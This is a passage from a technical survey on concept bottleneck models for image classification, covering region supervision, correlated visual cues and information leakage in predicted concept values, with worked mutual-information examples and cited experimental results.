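The gains range from 8.6 points on faces to 42.2 on birds. Evidence maps alone scored lower than the best other model on every dataset (last column), so the gains come from the marked regions. The model of Huang and colleagues scored 27.6 on birds in this comparison, well below the 56.2 of a sequential model in the style of Koh and colleagues.

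The method also needs few annotations. In one experiment, only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions, and the rest had only category labels. The model still beat the best competitor on all six datasets, by 3.4 points on monuments and up to 29.3 on birds, even though the competitors had their usual full supervision. Its category accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

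These scores overstate the improvement because the training terms reward evidence in the marked region, which is also what the score measures. The score is also lenient. In this version, the square only has to overlap the region, so a peak beside a small part counts as a hit, as Yan and colleagues point out.

The removal tests are more informative. They used a different removal procedure from the one in training and measured the drop in the concept value in standard deviations. Removing the named part lowered the value by 0.20 to 3.26 on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 for a model trained without the third term. Removing control regions caused average drops of at most 0.21. So the third term made predictions depend more on the named part, but adding it changed the trustworthiness score by at most about one point. A drop of 0.20 does not show strong dependence,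 even though every dataset had a trustworthiness score of at least 83%.

Better locations also did little to improve concept detection. On birds, the average precision of the concept predictions was 32.0% with the region terms and 32.8% without them. The region terms supervised only location, so the model still had to learn to recognize each concept from the concept labels.

### What each remedy needs and what it leaves

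Feature selection within categories, feature competition and region supervision each require different information beyond ordinary labels, and each deals with different cues.

| Remedy | Extra information | Cues it can reduce | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection within categories | instance-level labels that vary within a category | the category, and backgrounds typical of it | properties that vary together within a category |
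| Feature competition | groups of related attributes, and features that separate colour from texture | attributes of another kind, even on the same patch | cues that work for a whole group |
| Region supervision | outlines or positions of parts on some images | the background and neighbouring parts | other properties of the same patch |

The entry for feature competition describes the idea, which the 2014 formula did not carry out.

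Region supervision suits bird images, where most concepts name a part and class-level labels rule out selection within categories. It could also separate a car's wheels from its doors and mirrors. It is less useful for attributes without a clear outline, such as "pointiness", and does not help with concepts such as "timid".

A concept predictor can also use the category as a cue when the relevant region reveals it. The shape and markings of a wing, for example, may identify a bird's species. If wing colour is labelled by species, a predictor can still match the labels by recognising the species from the wing and reporting its usual colour. That predictor would give the wrong colour for an unusually coloured bird, even though it used the correct region of the photograph.

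"Brown" and "furry" are the clearest example of properties that regions cannot separate. An annotator would draw the same outline around the brown part of a bear as around the furry part. Removing that region removes both properties, so both predictors react, whichever property each has learned. Separating them requires either a method that treats colour and texture differently, such as the grouped features of 2014, or training images of animals that are brown or furry but not both.

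*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate correlated concepts without using image regions. It represents each concept as a direction in a trained network's internal activity and adjusts the directions of correlated concepts until they are nearly at right angles. This could in principle separate two properties of the same patch. But the adjustment only makes the two directions different, so the labelled images still have to determine which one represents fur, as with competition between features.

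## Leakage: concept values that say more than the concept

*Leakage* is information in a predicted concept value, about the label or other concepts, that the true concept value does not contain. It can occur even when the concept predictor uses the right part of an image. Suppose a "brown wing" predictor responds only to the wing and scores every brown wing above 0.5 and every other wing below it, but scores barred brown wings higher than plain ones. A label predictor can then use the score to separate barred species from plain ones, although "brown wing" covers only colour.

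A predictor relies on wrong evidence when it responds to something other than the named property, and it leaks when its output contains information beyond that property's value. Either fault can occur without the other. For example, a predictor that recognises a bird's species by its head and infers the usual wing colour relies on wrong evidence, but if it outputs only a "yes" or "no" that always matches the true value, it doesn't leak. Attribution maps and masking tests examine what a predictor responds to, so they don't detect leakage.

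### Information about the label and about other concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two kinds of leakage using *mutual information*. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ its predicted value, $C_j$ the true value of another concept and $Y$ the label. *Inter-concept leakage* means that the prediction contains more information about the other concept than the true value does, and *task leakage* means the same for the label:

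$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad\qquad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In an invented example, four classes of animal are equally likely, and a predictor for "brown" gives all animals in the same class the same score.

| Class | Brown | Striped | Score for "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.6 |
| C | no | no | 0.4 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor correctly classifies every animal as brown or not brown. The true value of "brown" narrows four classes to two, which gives one bit of information about the class. The score identifies the exact class, which gives two bits, so the extra bit is task leakage. A label predictor can predict the class correctly half of the time from the true value and every time from the score.

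The score also has inter-concept leakage. Knowing that an animal is brown doesn't help predict whether it has stripes, but the scores 0.9 and 0.1 occur only with stripes and the other two only without them. The score therefore contains one bit of information about stripes. Its correlation with stripes is still zero, because striped and unstriped animals both have an average score of 0.5.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. A user who confirms that an animal of class B is brown would raise its "brown" score from 0.6 to 1. The closest score that the label predictor was trained on is 0.9, so the predictor may change its correct answer from B to A.

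### Three ways to train the two parts

The independent, sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues differ in how much room their training leaves for leakage. In independent training, the label predictor $f$ receives only the zeros and ones of the true concepts, so it can't learn that 0.6 and 0.9 indicate different classes. In sequential training, $f$ can use any pattern in the outputs of the concept predictor $g$. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the label loss and the concept loss:

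$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

Joint training encourages leakage because the label loss also changes $g$. In the example, the ideal scores for "brown" would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The concept loss would be zero, but $f$ could not distinguish the two classes that share each score, so the label loss would be $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Scores of 0.99, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 raise the average concept loss only to 0.058 and let $f$ bring the label loss close to zero. Both sets of scores give 100% concept accuracy, but joint training favours the leaky ones unless $\lambda$ is above about 12.

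### Leakage without joint training

Training the concept predictor without the label does not prevent leakage, although Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested it would. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always false and contained no information about the answer. A sequentially trained model should have been right 50% of the time, but was right 69% of the time.

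The leak occurs because a classifier's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so the score preserves some of the image's position among the others. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the digit images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the digit experiment. Accuracy was 67.3% using the scores and 50.5% after rounding each score to "yes" or "no". They also built a dataset much like the four-class example, with four clusters of points and a concept unrelated to the label. There, the label could be predicted with 85.6% accuracy from the scores and 49.5% from the rounded values.

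Joint training causes far more leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. They trained a joint model on only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, the third decides the label, so a classifier given only their true values can reach an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values predicted the missing third concept with an area of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

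Mahinpei and colleagues tried two obvious fixes, and both failed. They added a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept, but the model did not reliably use it that way. They also used *concept whitening*, which makes the internal dimensions assigned to different concepts uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to the others, partly because uncorrelated values can depend on each other, as the score for "brown" depends on stripes in the example.

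### What rounding removes and what it costs

Researchers call rounded concept values *hard* and unrounded ones *soft*. A hard value either matches the true value or is wrong, so hard concepts leak only through their errors. For example, if a predictor misses brown wings mainly on one species, a miss is evidence for that species. Joint training can reward such misses.

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even hard concepts may not be safe, because a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. The true values of those concepts contain the same information, so this isn't leakage in the sense used here, but it shows that a long enough list of concepts can help identify the class whatever the concepts are called.

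Rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept. In another dataset that Lockhart and colleagues built, the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept helps predict the label. Rounded values gave 51.9% accuracy there. They proposed running the concept predictor many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded values. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset but left it at 49.7% on the four clusters, where any gain would have come from leakage.

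In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tried to recover the accuracy that models lose when they use hard concepts. One of their models adds a *side channel*, a set of extra values that carry information from the image to the label predictor alongside the concepts. The side channel improves accuracy, but according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), it makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

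Their other model predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can take the earlier ones into account. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its species accuracy on the birds was 76.1%, against 65.0% for a jointly trained hard model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, 69.2% against 67.3%. Park also points out that a correction directly updates only the concepts that come later in the chosen order.

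### Tests for leakage

A model's label accuracy doesn't fall when it leaks, so researchers need other tests. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, try to predict the label from the concepts that should be least useful for it. They sort the $k$ concepts by the correlation of their true values with the label, lowest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values. If $\text{gap}_\ell$ is the F1 score from predicted values minus the F1 score from true values, the leakage score is

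$$\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\,0)$$

where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1. For the digits without 4s and 5s, the true values are useless and the predicted ones are not, so the gap is positive. The linear classifiers limit the test, however. In the four-class example, no single threshold on the score for "brown" separates striped from unstriped animals. Debole and colleagues applied this and other measures to models whose concept labels come from vision-language models, and found that accurate concepts were not reliably good ones in other respects.

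A second measure estimates how much the predicted concepts add about the label for someone who already knows the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it as

$$I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula. In the four-class example it gives one bit. For real models, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and one on the true and predicted concepts together, and subtract their average losses.

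In tests on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimate fell as the leakage did in nearly all settings. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity but can happen when each term comes from an imperfect classifier. The formula also counts uncertainty about a concept as leakage, because a score of 0.6 for a blurred wing can be informative about the label even when it encodes nothing beyond that uncertainty.

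De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced the concepts with random words in an existing method that uses an object detector to label training images automatically. The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network on the birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The method assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and looks for it only in images of those classes, so any word assigned to a species becomes a label for that species. This is an extreme version of the problem with class-level labels.

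De Santis and colleagues then had every concept labelled across all images. Accuracy dropped sharply for both random words and real concepts. Real concepts did better than random words when each prediction could use only a few concepts, but with ten or more, random words did about as well in their own model. If a model has as many concept scores as the underlying network has features, and each score is a weighted sum of those features, the label predictor can usually undo the sums and recover the features. Limiting the number of concepts per prediction makes this harder, but De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't eliminate leakage.

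Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they were unrelated to the pictures, and retrained several models on small photographs from 100 classes. Hard models fell to 1.0% accuracy, which is chance. A *label-free* model learns its concepts from image-text similarities instead of human labels and passes on unrounded values. It still got 65.3% with shuffled similarities, compared with 64.8% for the real ones.

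Correcting concept values also made the label-free model less accurate. On a similar dataset with ten classes, Park replaced 50 of the 143 concept values with the correct ones, and the label-free model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the hard model's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. Part of the fall may come from how Park had to translate a "yes" or "no" into the label-free model's own scale, but a model that relied on what its concepts mean should have benefited from correct values.

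### Limiting the information in concept values

Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty for information about the image to the training of existing bottleneck models. If $X$ is the image, $Z$ the network's internal features and $\hat C$ the predicted concepts, the aim is to maximise

$$I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y) - \beta\,I(X;\hat C)$$

In practice, the usual concept loss replaces the first term and the usual label loss replaces the second. The third term penalizes all the information that the concept values contain about the image, so the model should discard details that don't help reduce either loss.

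The experiments measured leakage with two existing *impurity scores*. The oracle score captures unwanted information within single concept values, and the niche score captures unwanted information spread across several. Lower scores are better. The table gives results for three kinds of bird model, without and with the version of the penalty that estimates $I(X;\hat C)$ directly.

| Model | Oracle score | Niche score | Species accuracy |
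|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.69 → 2.00 | 66.3 → 62.3 | 70.8% → 72.6% |
| Hard, joint | 4.31 → 2.56 | 65.0 → 59.5 | 65.0% → 65.5% |
| Hard, independent | 3.77 → 3.69 | 65.2 → 64.9 | 64.4% → 69.1% |

The penalty more than halved the oracle score of the soft joint model but hardly changed that of the independent model, whose training encouraged leakage less. It raised the soft joint model's accuracy on the combined a-Pascal and a-Yahoo data from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts.

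The penalty may not work for the stated reason. The independent model gained the most accuracy of the three, though its leakage barely changed. Galliamov and colleagues also found that ordinary bottleneck models sometimes kept less information about the image than the penalised ones. They think the ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest.

The objective doesn't rule out task leakage either. In the four-class example, the extra bit about the class adds 1 to $I(\hat C;Y)$ and incurs a penalty of only $\beta$, which Galliamov and colleagues set to 0.5. The penalty reduces the gain from such leakage, but only the concept loss directly discourages it. The impurity scores might not reveal it, since they measure information about other concepts, not the label.

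### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects the concepts on its list. If the concepts don't determine the label, an accurate model must get the missing information from elsewhere in the image.

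In the main experiment, the bird models had only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model named 47.6% of the species correctly. A second model, which added 500 unnamed values to the 22 concepts, got 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the first.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and is separate from the part of each concept's representation that a user changes in an intervention. To encourage both properties, the training adds another label loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value, so the label predictor has to work with correct concepts and the extra information together.

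As Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges, several leaky models trained without this loss almost stopped responding to interventions when the concept list was incomplete. Adding the loss made interventions improve their accuracy again. It also led the model with 500 unnamed values to weight the concepts much as the independent model did. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

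These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. Five large weights can match while hundreds of small ones decide the outcome. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must also come from the unnamed values, since the two models predict the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But a user can recompute such a model's prediction from its 22 concept values, so those values fully explain the prediction, even though they may be too few to identify the species.

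The extra information may also include correlated cues. The first condition requires everything in the image that helps predict the label. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, where each species had its own kind of background, this would include the background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks. That is true, but people often choose a bottleneck model to see what a prediction depends on.

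The disagreement is narrower than it looks because, in the model with 500 unnamed values, most of the extra information can sit outside the named concepts, so "brown wing" can still mean brown wing. By the definition used here, information in a separate channel isn't leakage. A separate channel is a reasonable choice when accuracy matters most, as long as users know how much of each prediction comes through it. That doesn't justify scores like those in the four-class example, where the named value itself contains the extra information.

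### How close the parallel with early attribute classifiers is

Inter-concept leakage resembles Farhadi and colleagues' finding that their predictions of "wheel" and "metallic" were more strongly correlated than the true labels. If a "wheel" classifier responds to metal, its output can contain more information about metal than the true wheel label does. This fits the definition of inter-concept leakage, and the cause here is that the classifier uses the wrong evidence. Comparing correlations would miss some leakage, such as the information about stripes in the four-class example, where the correlation is zero.

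The early attribute scores probably contained extra information about categories too, since they measured how far an image lay from a boundary. This may be one reason Farhadi and colleagues correctly named far more a-Yahoo objects with a second classifier trained on the attribute outputs than by matching those outputs to written descriptions. Training on the outputs corresponds to sequential training, while matching them to descriptions is closer to independent training. The difference doesn't measure leakage, because the second classifier also had training images of the new categories.

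Task leakage through joint training has no close counterpart in classifiers trained without a category loss. The standard attribute classifiers learned from attribute labels alone, so training never rewarded them for encoding the category in their scores. Class-level labels made the category a perfect cue, but a classifier that matched them exactly would output only the attribute value listed for the class. A jointly trained bottleneck model can lower its total loss by encoding the class in its concept values, even if every image is labeled correctly and the model uses the right part of each one. Instance-level labels and marked regions help against correlated cues but do not remove that incentive.
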